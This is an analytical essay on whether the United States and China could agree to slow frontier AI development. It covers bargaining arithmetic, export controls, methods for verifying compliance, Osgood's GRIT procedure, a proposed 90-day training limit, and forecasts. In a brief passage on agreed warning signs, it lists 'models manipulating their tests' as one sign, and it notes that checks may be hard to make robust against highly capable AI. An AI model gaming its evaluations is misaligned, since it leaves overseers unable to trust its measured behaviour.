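Suppose, with invented numbers, that both governments value being first in AI at 100, being level at 70, being second at 40 and a disaster at 0. Without a deal, China has a 10% chance of ending up first, 30% of drawing level and 60% of staying second, for an expected value of 55. But a race carries a 20% risk of disaster, so no deal is worth 0.8 × 55, or 44, to China. A deal would cut the risk to 5%.

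| Outcome | Worth to China | Worth to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 44 | 68 |
| Both slow to the same rate, and China stays second | 38 | 95 |
| Both stop at the same ceiling and end up level | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Both slow to the same rate, and the United States gives China benefits worth 10 points | 47.5 | 85.5 |
| No deal, and the United States holds China back, leaving it a 10% chance of drawing level and none of being first | 34.4 | 77.6 |

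China turns down the equal slowdown because it values signing at 38 and refusing at 44. The United States narrowly turns down the equal ceiling. Washington could still get an equal slowdown by adding benefits, which would raise the value of signing for China to 47.5, or by holding China back if it refused, which would cut the value of refusing to 34.4. China would also accept the equal slowdown with nothing added if it put the risk of disaster in a race above about 31%.

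Whether China would sign an equal slowdown depends largely on how bad Beijing thinks second place is. In a Lawfare essay, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that second place could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent whose AI gave it unassailable military dominance. A government that saw AI mainly as a set of useful tools would mind second place less. If it valued second place at 60, the equal slowdown would be worth 57 to it and no deal about 54, so it would sign. That assumes it also believes a race is dangerous, which a government that sees AI as a tool may not.

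Some people in Beijing may distrust the idea of a bargain. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation there in which the American columnist mentioned that Washington and Moscow slowly learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis. His Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

### Threats, chips and parity

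In October 2026 Salib and Goldstein argued that China will refuse permanent second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Throttling means holding back China's AI development from outside, for instance by cutting off its chip supply. China could escape it by agreeing to pace its own development.

The threat has to be credible, and carrying it out could be dangerous. In the example, throttling China is worth 77.6 to the United States if the risk of disaster stays at 20%. If throttling provoked Beijing enough to push the risk above 30%, Washington would do better to leave China alone, and Beijing could ignore the threat. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) lists harsher ways to slow a rival that refuses inspection, such as sabotaging key suppliers, poisoning training data and attacking the chips. These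 seem even more likely to start a conflict.

Dario Amodei wants to keep export controls while the two countries talk. In January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). A year earlier he told ChinaTalk that controls give the United States a lead, part of which it can use for safety. They also make it harder for China to catch up without a deal, which lowers the value of refusing one. But if the controls stay whatever China does, the United States cannot offer to lift them in return for signing. Unlike Goldstein and Salib's plan, Amodei's gives China no way to end the pressure.

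Amodei supports a mutual slowdown in principle. In the February 2026 interview *Anthropic's Chief on A.I*, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him about a five-year slowdown agreed with China. Amodei said he would be "all for it" if both countries could enforce and verify it, even if his own company had to slow down. He doubted this would happen. He believed the Biden administration had approached China about the dangers and found little interest, and he said it was "really cheap" for Chinese officials to say AI should slow down.

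He was more hopeful about narrow limits. He thought even North Korea might join a treaty that stopped AI models from helping people make biological weapons, because no dictator wants those weapons to spread. He did not expect countries to give up building the next most powerful model, which he thought was worth tens of trillions of dollars commercially and could determine which country was the leading power. He cited the Biological Weapons Convention as a success for restraint, calling the Soviet record "somewhat more unclear". That record was dreadful, and it supports his demand for verification better than his optimism about treaties against horrifying weapons.

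Other proposals would let China buy more chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of the chips China makes, while keeping China behind the United States in total computing power by a fixed margin. Washington could offer such sales in exchange for limits on training. It would have to limit the number of chips as well as their quality, since Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are older but still capable.

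Beijing may want US chips less than Chinese companies such as Alibaba do. When Trump allowed some sales in December 2025, the Carnegie Endowment noted that he seemed to have received nothing in return, and that China's government had signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei products. Beijing has wanted its own supply chain since long before the export controls, so an offer of chips would work best if it came before Huawei could meet demand. Chips are also hard to take back, so Washington would be wise to deliver them in stages.

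The United States has not yet decided whether to bargain with China over chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, contrasts a transactional approach to China with strict enforcement of export controls, and describes something in between as more likely. In that case, Beijing could gain little from a deal and lose little by refusing one.

Parity would be a more generous offer. Goldstein and Salib earlier proposed a joint laboratory so that neither country would face the danger of coming second. A post on Continuations proposes a cap that would let both countries keep building new data centres up to a limit. It argues that the cap would give China time to build up demand at home, let the United States fix its energy policy, and stop AI companies from spending ever more for shrinking returns. The obvious American objection is that Washington would be giving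 up a lead that both Democrats and Republicans want to keep, and that a joint laboratory would also give China the best American methods.

A deal need not feel like a sacrifice to either side. Rodriguez and Cox introduce a podcast interview about Plan A, a proposed agreement between the two countries to slow AI. Under it, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. If Chinese officials believed this forecast, they might see a slowdown as a safer way to get most of the benefits. Officials who expected AI to bring only ordinary growth would have less reason to fear a race.

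### Agreed brakes and smaller steps

Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants the two countries to agree in advance on warning signs instead of negotiating about speed. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs showed that safeguards could not keep up with the approaching danger, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, and that it is enough if cheating would probably be noticed and would hurt whoever did it.

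This approach avoids an argument about equal rates, but the country in front would usually meet the warning signs first. American companies would then have to slow down while Chinese ones continued until they reached the same point. That resembles the equal ceiling in the example, which suits China but which the United States narrowly refuses. According to Amodei, AI had been speeding up AI research since the summer of 2026, so one of Wagman's warning signs may have appeared before anyone could agree on how to respond.

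Other writers think only smaller steps are possible. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that Washington fears a slowdown would let China catch up, while Beijing fears it would leave China further behind. They propose that the two governments cooperate on containing AI-driven cyberattacks before these spread through other countries and shared software, which wouldn't require either government to trust the other or slow down. The Carnegie Endowment similarly argues for sharing tests and safeguards, since the next breakthrough in testing could well come from China.

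A harsher assessment from the Council on Foreign Relations rates China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low, and recommends combining targeted dialogue with maximum pressure. That may be right, but the assessment rests on China's behavior in looser talks, because Beijing has not had to respond to a robust proposal. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the two governments to explore pacing as well in their September dialogue. Small steps might make a larger one easier, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that suspicions about intent, access and verification could disrupt any official discussion of AI safety.

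### What each kind of check can find

Vice President JD Vance once said he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not do the same. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes him to illustrate the assurance dilemma, in which each government needs a way to know whether the other is keeping a deal, even if both want one.

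Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and European researchers, point out that negotiators first have to turn an aim such as "slow down" into claims that someone can check. A limit on the compute used in any training run is checkable in principle, unlike a promise of "responsible development". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need rules about advanced hardware.

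| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips missing from declared sites | Older or smuggled chips with poor records | Possible now, if chipmakers open their books |
| Satellites and power data | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what the computers are doing | Already in use |
| Checks in or beside chips | Whether declared chips are training a model or running one | Undeclared chips, and perhaps skilled tampering | Pilots on a few racks |
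| Inspectors | Training runs, research plans and the use of AI agents | Laboratories that nobody has declared | Possible now, if both governments agree |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and intentions | Whatever insiders dare not report | Depends on legal protection |

**Chips and data centres.** Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could use their production and sales records to work out how many exist, then compare that total with the number in declared data centres. Continuations likens this to the way the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material. If records showed a million chips and inspectors found 970,000, they would have to look for the other 30,000. That is more than OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, though far too few to train a frontier model of 2026. China would also have to declare smuggled American chips, which it would probably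 do only if Washington promised not to punish the buyers.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Continuations argues that data centres drawing a gigawatt or more are easier to spot than uranium enrichment plants, because they are visible from space and give off a lot of heat. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers secret data centres hard to detect and recommends tracking chips instead. Both can be right, since a government that wanted to hide computers would avoid building such large sites. Satellite estimates are also rough, as Epoch AI's wide range for the Horinger complex showed, and images cannot show what the computers are running.

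Compliance could be checked through the hardware, either by having chips keep a signed record of their own work or by monitoring them with separate devices. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that uses separate devices, called network taps, to copy the traffic between machines. The operator commits to a record of this traffic that cannot be altered later. Inspectors then choose samples at random and examine them in a room cut off from outside networks, which lets them tell whether the chips were training a model or running one, and whether that model was permitted.

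Random sampling works well against large violations. If 1% of the records involve forbidden work, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% do, the chance is 26%. These figures assume that the inspectors can recognise a violation and that the taps capture everything.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to verification than one might expect, because each country could prove its compliance without revealing too much to its rival. According to Lawfare, some cryptographic techniques let one country run agreed code on its private data and let the other confirm the result without seeing the data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that combines special hardware in each country's data centres with a shared data centre that both have verified, where such computations could take place.

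None of this is ready for a treaty. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* describes a pilot on one rack of H200 chips and another company's trials on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo makes such equipment, so it has reason to be optimistic. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres switch back on, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very hard to build checks that highly capable AI cannot defeat.

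AI Frontiers argues that governments could check compliance without waiting for new technology by putting inspectors inside the laboratories. American and Chinese inspectors could read, but not alter, the messages, work logs, code and chip-use records of the other country's companies. They could also question employees and walk around the data centres. Companies already log their experiments in detail, and AI systems could search those logs for signs of a breach. With this access, inspectors could check fine-grained rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on research without human involvement.

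American companies would object that Chinese inspectors could learn their secrets. AI Frontiers replies that both countries can already steal most of these secrets through spies and hacking. This reply is somewhat weak, because theft takes effort and may fail, while an inspector can read the logs every day. American laboratories are ahead, so China would learn more from the exchange. Inspection would therefore be part of what China gets in return, which could help persuade Beijing to sign but could also lead Washington to refuse.

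Anthropic has begun to admit evaluators, which is a smaller version of the idea. Amodei called them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, but Beijing would have to trust an American group to report on an American company. Foreign inspection has a precedent in China, where the IAEA already visits civil nuclear sites, but frontier AI laboratories would be far more sensitive.

**Whistleblowers.** Employees can reveal a secret project that every other method has missed. A United Nations brief (2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers and warns that companies' self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. But governments cannot rely on insiders to come forward, and a defector may do so only after many years, as happened with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Americans who expose a secret training run may lose their jobs, while a Chinese engineer who told foreigners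 about one could face prison. Beijing would therefore probably learn of an American breach sooner than Washington would learn of a Chinese one.

### Progress that leaves little trace

A better training method may be only a few lines of code, which satellites cannot detect. Suppose a treaty caps the compute used to train a model, and researchers then find methods that achieve the same result with a third of the compute. A developer could obey the cap and still build a model that would previously have required three times the permitted compute. To keep capabilities from rising, the two countries would have to cut the cap to a third, but they might not know that the new methods existed.

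Researchers still need chips to test their ideas, so inspectors could look for large experiments. Small ones would be easy to disguise as ordinary work, and a laboratory could save up its discoveries until the agreement ended or until it decided to break out. More generally, *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that it is harder to prove that something is not happening than that it is. Showing inspectors the runs it has declared would not let China prove that no researcher anywhere has found a better method.

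Inspectors could test finished models as well as measure training inputs. If a model improved much more than its declared training would explain, they could demand an explanation. A laboratory that hid its best model would escape this check, so testing would work best alongside a count of the chips.

### Why good checks make sincerity matter less

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country that cheats on joint restraint gets 5 instead of 4, and if both sides race, each gets 2. Suppose the other side has a probability d of catching the cheating early and starting to race too, which leaves the cheat with 2. Cheating then yields an average of 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d. That is less than 4 when d is above 1/3, so even a government with no interest in safety would do better by complying.

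Checks also protect a country that keeps its word. In the assurance game, A had to be more than 67% confident that B would hold back, because restraining alone was worth 0 to A and a joint race was worth 2. If A has an 80% chance of detecting B's cheating in time to race too, restraining while B cheats is worth 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, on average. A then needs to be only about 29% confident that B will hold back.

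American officials would then have much less need to decide whether Chinese warnings about AI were sincere. But they would have to notice a breach before it gave China a decisive advantage, and be willing to respond. They would also have to trust China about anything that counting chips and other checks could not detect, above all research into better methods. A tight limit on compute would reduce how much either country could gain by cheating.

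## Why the question stays open until an offer is made

Outsiders cannot observe whether China would match Western restraint until someone offers it restraint to match. The events of 2026 produced no such offer, so the question is about as open as it was before. Good verification would make Beijing's sincerity less important, but only once someone has proposed a deal to verify.

### How each side's doubts keep the question open

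Suppose the analyst who put the chance of Chinese reciprocity at 20% advises a president who will propose a joint slowdown only if he thinks the chance is at least one in three. He therefore makes no proposal. A year later China has not slowed down, but the analyst would have expected that whether or not China was willing to reciprocate, since nobody offered it anything. Her estimate is still about 20%, and she gives the same advice. If China would have accepted, she never finds out. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone's beliefs fit what they observe but may be wrong about what would happen if someone chose differently.

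Distrust can keep Beijing from making an offer too. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. An official who believes this will suspect an American offer and see little point in making one. Each government may then take the other's silence for unwillingness.

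According to Thorbecke, the prevailing assumption in the United States is that cooperation with Beijing on frontier risks is impossible. *America First* observes that people who know how hard global coordination is may be inclined not to try. Public enthusiasm for speed does not explain this reluctance. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. However, someone can dislike the pace of AI and still oppose a deal with China.

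Talks do not necessarily break the impasse. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a regular dialogue in which each side shares how it evaluates and reduces specific risks, and stresses that this "is not a negotiation at all". Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think that neither country is ready to slow down but that the two still have plenty to discuss. That is probably true now, but a government's readiness to slow down depends partly on what the other side offers, and this kind of dialogue involves no offers. It would help mainly by reducing suspicion enough for one government to risk making one.

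### What outsiders can infer without an offer

One could object that no offer is needed to find out whether China would match Western restraint, because governments regularly judge each other's intentions from doctrine, spending and past conduct. China's stated policy makes AI development the first priority, the state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and China has refused to limit its nuclear arsenal while it is behind.

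Doctrine and spending are weak evidence of whether China would reciprocate restraint, because both took shape while the United States was racing. A government in an assurance game races when it expects its rival to race, and so does a government in deadlock. Suppose China had a 0.9 chance of spending this heavily under present conditions if it would reciprocate, and a 0.97 chance if it would not. The likelihood ratio is about 0.93, which lowers the analyst's estimate that China would reciprocate from 20% to 19%.

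China's past conduct is better evidence because it includes answers to real proposals, and it justifies a starting estimate of 20% rather than 50%. But those proposals concerned other technologies on other terms, so they can't settle how Beijing would answer a proposal on AI.

Even without an offer, evidence about what China would do if the Americans slowed could change the analyst's estimate much more. If American intelligence obtained a Politburo paper with plans to exploit any American slowdown, she should cut her estimate sharply. If she learned that Chinese ministries had drafted limits on training and were arguing about how to check American compliance, she should raise it.

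Even perfect intelligence about Chinese leaders' intentions might not answer the question. They may not have decided how they would respond to an offer, because nobody has made them choose.

Before an offer is made, observing China is most useful for designing the offer. It can show whether Beijing has the means to make its companies comply and which terms Beijing would almost certainly reject.

### What makes an offer a real test

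A tested offer has to meet the conditions that no proposal met in 2026, and Washington would learn more from the reply if the offer was also costly, checkable and limited in time:

| The offer should be | Because otherwise |
|---|---|
| Made by someone with authority over American developers | Beijing can ignore it without revealing anything |
| Specific about what each side must do | Beijing can agree to the words and change nothing |
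| Conditional on a Chinese response | China gets the same benefit whether it responds or not |
| Costly to the United States | Beijing may dismiss it as talk or propaganda |
| Checkable by both sides | Nobody can tell compliance from pretence |
| Limited in time | Beijing can gain by putting off its answer |

Most of what the leaders have said is not specific enough to settle the question. That includes Xi's call in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control, reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

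It is easier to overlook how much an offer would require each government to give up. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty that would affect AI development only if and when models came too close to posing global threats. This may be a sensible way to get two wary governments to sign. But if both expected to reach the threshold years later, they would give up almost nothing by signing now, and even a government that planned to break its word might sign. The treaty would therefore not test either government's restraint until the limits took effect.

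Washington could make a conditional offer in two ways. It could promise to slow down once China agreed to do the same, which would risk little beyond some embarrassment if Beijing refused. Or it could slow down first for a fixed period and continue only if China joined in. Going first would require a larger sacrifice and be harder to dismiss as a trick, so China's reply should be more informative.

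### Osgood's method

Osgood, the psychologist whose advice the nuclear withdrawals of 1991 resembled, worked out a procedure for going first in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. It runs roughly as follows:

1. One side publicly announces that it intends to reduce tension through a series of steps.
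2. It announces each step in advance, says when it will happen, and explains how it fits the series.
3. It invites the other side to respond, but leaves the form of the response open.
4. It carries out the step on schedule, in a way the other side can check, even without a promise in return.
5. It keeps going for a few small steps, because a suspicious rival may need more than one before it believes them.
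6. If the other side responds, the next step is bigger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side retaliates just enough to cancel the gain, and then renews the invitation.

No step may leave the side taking it unable to defend itself. Osgood was writing about nuclear powers, which could give up quite a lot and still deter an attack.

Experiments support the method in a simplified setting. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent they believed was a person. One version of the opponent followed GRIT: it stated its general intention, announced its choices, kept its word and retaliated somewhat when players exploited it. Another made deceptive announcements, and a third silently played tit for tat, copying the player's last move. Both groups and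 individuals cooperated most with the GRIT opponent. The comparison with silent tit for tat suggests that explaining a concession in advance makes it more effective.

The evidence is less clear on how hard to retaliate. In a related experiment, players whose opponent had matched the penalties they imposed were at first more cooperative than players whose opponent had retaliated with a fixed 5 or 20 points. The effect faded, presumably because the opponent kept cooperating even when players exploited its promises. Players who had met no retaliation did not cooperate significantly less.

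These games resemble the AI race in structure, but their stakes are lower. A player who is exploited in round 4 loses a few points and has 26 rounds left, while the United States might have time for only two or three steps. The players also started out equal, whereas a country that is behind may see a generous gesture from the leader as an attempt to lock in its lead.

### A first step on AI

Washington could begin with testing before release, which GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* identifies as the strongest point of agreement between the two countries. The paper describes an American executive order of June 2026 that tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before its public release. The United States could announce that its leading companies would observe the full 30 days, and invite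 China to do the same. Beijing could comply easily because it already makes companies register and test their models, as the Carnegie Endowment points out. Its acceptance would therefore reveal little about whether China would slow its training, but the offer would make a good opening gesture in Osgood's sense.

The next step would be to test whether China would match American restraint. The president and the heads of the leading American AI companies could announce that for 90 days from a stated date, no company will start a training run larger than its own largest so far. Outside evaluators would confirm this, and Chinese experts could question them. The limit would lapse after 90 days unless China adopted the same rule and accepted equivalent checks. If it did, the limit would continue for another 90 days and the two governments would discuss something more ambitious.

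Tying the limit to each company's own record matters. If the rule banned only runs above a size that American companies had reached and Chinese ones had not, China could accept it without giving up anything. But a limit tied to each company's record roughly preserves the American lead, so Beijing might ask for a common ceiling instead. A test should leave room for such a counteroffer.

If a 90-day limit reduced American progress by about a third and China did not match it, an eight-month American lead would shrink by one month. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, count on the follower effect to slow China too, and partly for that reason suggest that it may be good to start with domestic rules and then try to extend them to other countries. Over 90 days, the follower effect would probably be small.

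| China's reply | What it would suggest about reciprocity |
|---|---|
| Adopts the rule, with dates and checks | Strong evidence for |
| Makes a counteroffer with figures, such as a common ceiling | Fairly strong evidence for |
| Asks detailed questions about thresholds and inspectors | Some evidence for |
| Demands chips first | Ambiguous until Washington names a price |
| Praises the step and does nothing | Some evidence against |
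| Refuses every version, including a common ceiling | Strong evidence against |
| Accepts, then secretly starts larger runs | Very strong evidence against |

Suppose China has a 70% chance of adopting the rule or making a serious counteroffer if it is willing to reciprocate, and a 10% chance of appearing to do so if it is not. Either reply would raise the analyst's estimate that China is willing from 20% to 64%, and receiving neither would lower it to 8%. General engagement raised it only to 24%.

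### When the step is worth taking

Whether Washington should take the first step depends on three quantities. Let B be the net benefit if China matches it, c the cost if China does not, and p the probability that China does. The step has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)c, which is positive when

p > c / (B + c).

If B is 10 and c is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so even a president who thought China would very probably refuse should take the step. If c is 10, the threshold is 50%, so he should take it only if he thinks China is more likely than not to respond. If p is 20%, the step with a c of 1 gains 1.2 on average, while the step with a c of 10 loses 6. This arithmetic underlies Osgood's advice to start small and shows why someone can consistently support a 90-day limit and oppose a unilateral moratorium.

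B must count only the benefits this step would lead to. Even if AI might kill everyone, B is not practically infinite, and not just any chance of success will do, because a matched 90-day limit does not prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a full agreement would be worth 100, and a matched first step would raise the chance of getting one from 5% to 15%. B is then 10, plus whatever good the 90 days do directly. If the step raised the chance only to 10%, B would be about 5 and the threshold would be 17%.

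The relevant p is also lower than the chance that China would reciprocate on some terms. With the figures above, there is a 20% chance that China is willing and a 70% chance that a willing China gives a serious answer, so the chance of real success is 14%. The step is still worth taking if B is 10, but narrowly falls short if B is 5.

The downside of an offer needs to be weighed with the same care. It includes the lost month and the political damage to a president whose gesture Beijing ignores. Even a refusal would have some value, though, because Washington would know more when it planned its next move. Under this rule, the answer varies from case to case, but China's probable refusal is not by itself a sufficient reason never to ask.

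### How a test could mislead

A false positive occurs when China passes the test but would not match restraint that mattered. It could accept the rule for 90 days while its companies were busy with runs already under way, or cheat where inspectors could not see. In the example, even after China gives a serious answer, there is still a 36% chance that it was never willing. Verification would help against cheating, but it would not help if China sincerely kept small promises because they were small.

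This limitation is serious because a government might give up three months of larger training runs to improve relations and still refuse to give up superintelligence. Osgood's answer is to raise the stakes gradually, so that each success supports the next step. But the largest step always goes beyond what earlier ones have tested, and cheating on it would bring the most gain.

The opposite error is a false negative, in which China refuses one set of terms but would have accepted another. If Washington offered only the permanent second place that Salib expects China to reject, a willing China might have a 20% chance of giving a serious answer, against 5% for an unwilling one. A refusal would then lower the analyst's estimate that China is willing only to 17%, but many Americans would treat it as proof that China is unwilling.

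The dispute over American chip sales in May 2026 shows how this can happen. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai complained that American officials blamed the uncertainty on whether Chinese buyers wanted to proceed, and glossed over American licensing conditions and security reviews that affected whether the sales could go through. The Fudan account is partisan too, but outsiders who saw only that the chips remained unsold could not have told which explanation was right. Offering several packages would reduce the ambiguity, because if Beijing turned down equal rates, a common ceiling and a version that included chips, it would be much harder to blame the terms for the refusal.

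Another objection is that delay favours the side that is behind. CSIS's *A Summit of Equals*, a column about the wider relationship, judges that "Beijing clearly believes time is on its side". A government with that belief might keep asking questions about an offer while its companies caught up. This danger is real if American companies hold back while they wait, and it is the main reason for the deadline. If both countries keep developing AI at full speed during the talks, China gains nothing from prolonging them. However, Washington would have to be willing to let the limit lapse on day 90, even though Chinese diplomats might well be asking for two more weeks.

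### Forecasts of an agreement

Forecasts can partly substitute for a test. In June 2026, before the autumn's calls for pacing, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 at 9%. Journalists and specialists have been similarly doubtful about a large deal. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks.

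Forecasts of a treaty have been unstable. They also depend heavily on how someone words the question:

| Forecast question | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | October 2024 | 20% | 30% |
| The same question | August 2025 | 16% | 25% |
| Both countries have signed such a treaty | December 2024 | 35% | 58% |

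The first two rows come from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* and *Forecasting AI Futures*, and the last from its *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*. Countries can sign a treaty without becoming party to it, as the US and China both did with the nuclear test ban, but that hardly seems enough to explain a gap of nearly 30 points for 2035. A treaty that only monitored AI would also count, and it need not slow development.

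Foreign policy experts are gloomy as well. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that drew 362 responses between April and June 2026. Asked how coherent AI governance would be in 2035 on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 80% of respondents answered below 50, and the median was 29. Another question, in CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked them to assume that a binding multilateral framework had emerged and say what would have brought it about. The largest group thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route, but the question didn't ask whether they expected such an agreement, and CFR itself calls one "a dim prospect". The survey is also better evidence of American expectations than of Chinese intentions, since 84% of respondents lived in North America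 and only 3% in East Asia and the Pacific.

These numbers are forecasts of an agreement, not of whether China would reciprocate if asked. An agreement requires one side to make a serious offer and the other to accept it, so a low forecast may reflect doubt about either. If the chance of a serious offer before 2029 is 90%, a 9% chance of agreement implies that an offer would succeed one time in ten. If the chance of an offer is only 30%, the same 9% implies that it would succeed three times in ten, which is well above the threshold for a first step that gives up little. A president who reads 9% as the chance that China would accept may decide not to make an offer, which would prolong the impasse.

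Forecasters could avoid the confusion by answering a conditional question: if an American president publicly proposes a matched and checkable limit on training, with a deadline, will China accept it or make a specific counteroffer before the deadline? Metaculus already hosts questions that ask for one estimate if an event happens and another if it doesn't. Even a rough estimate would be more useful than the 9% to a president deciding whether to make the offer.
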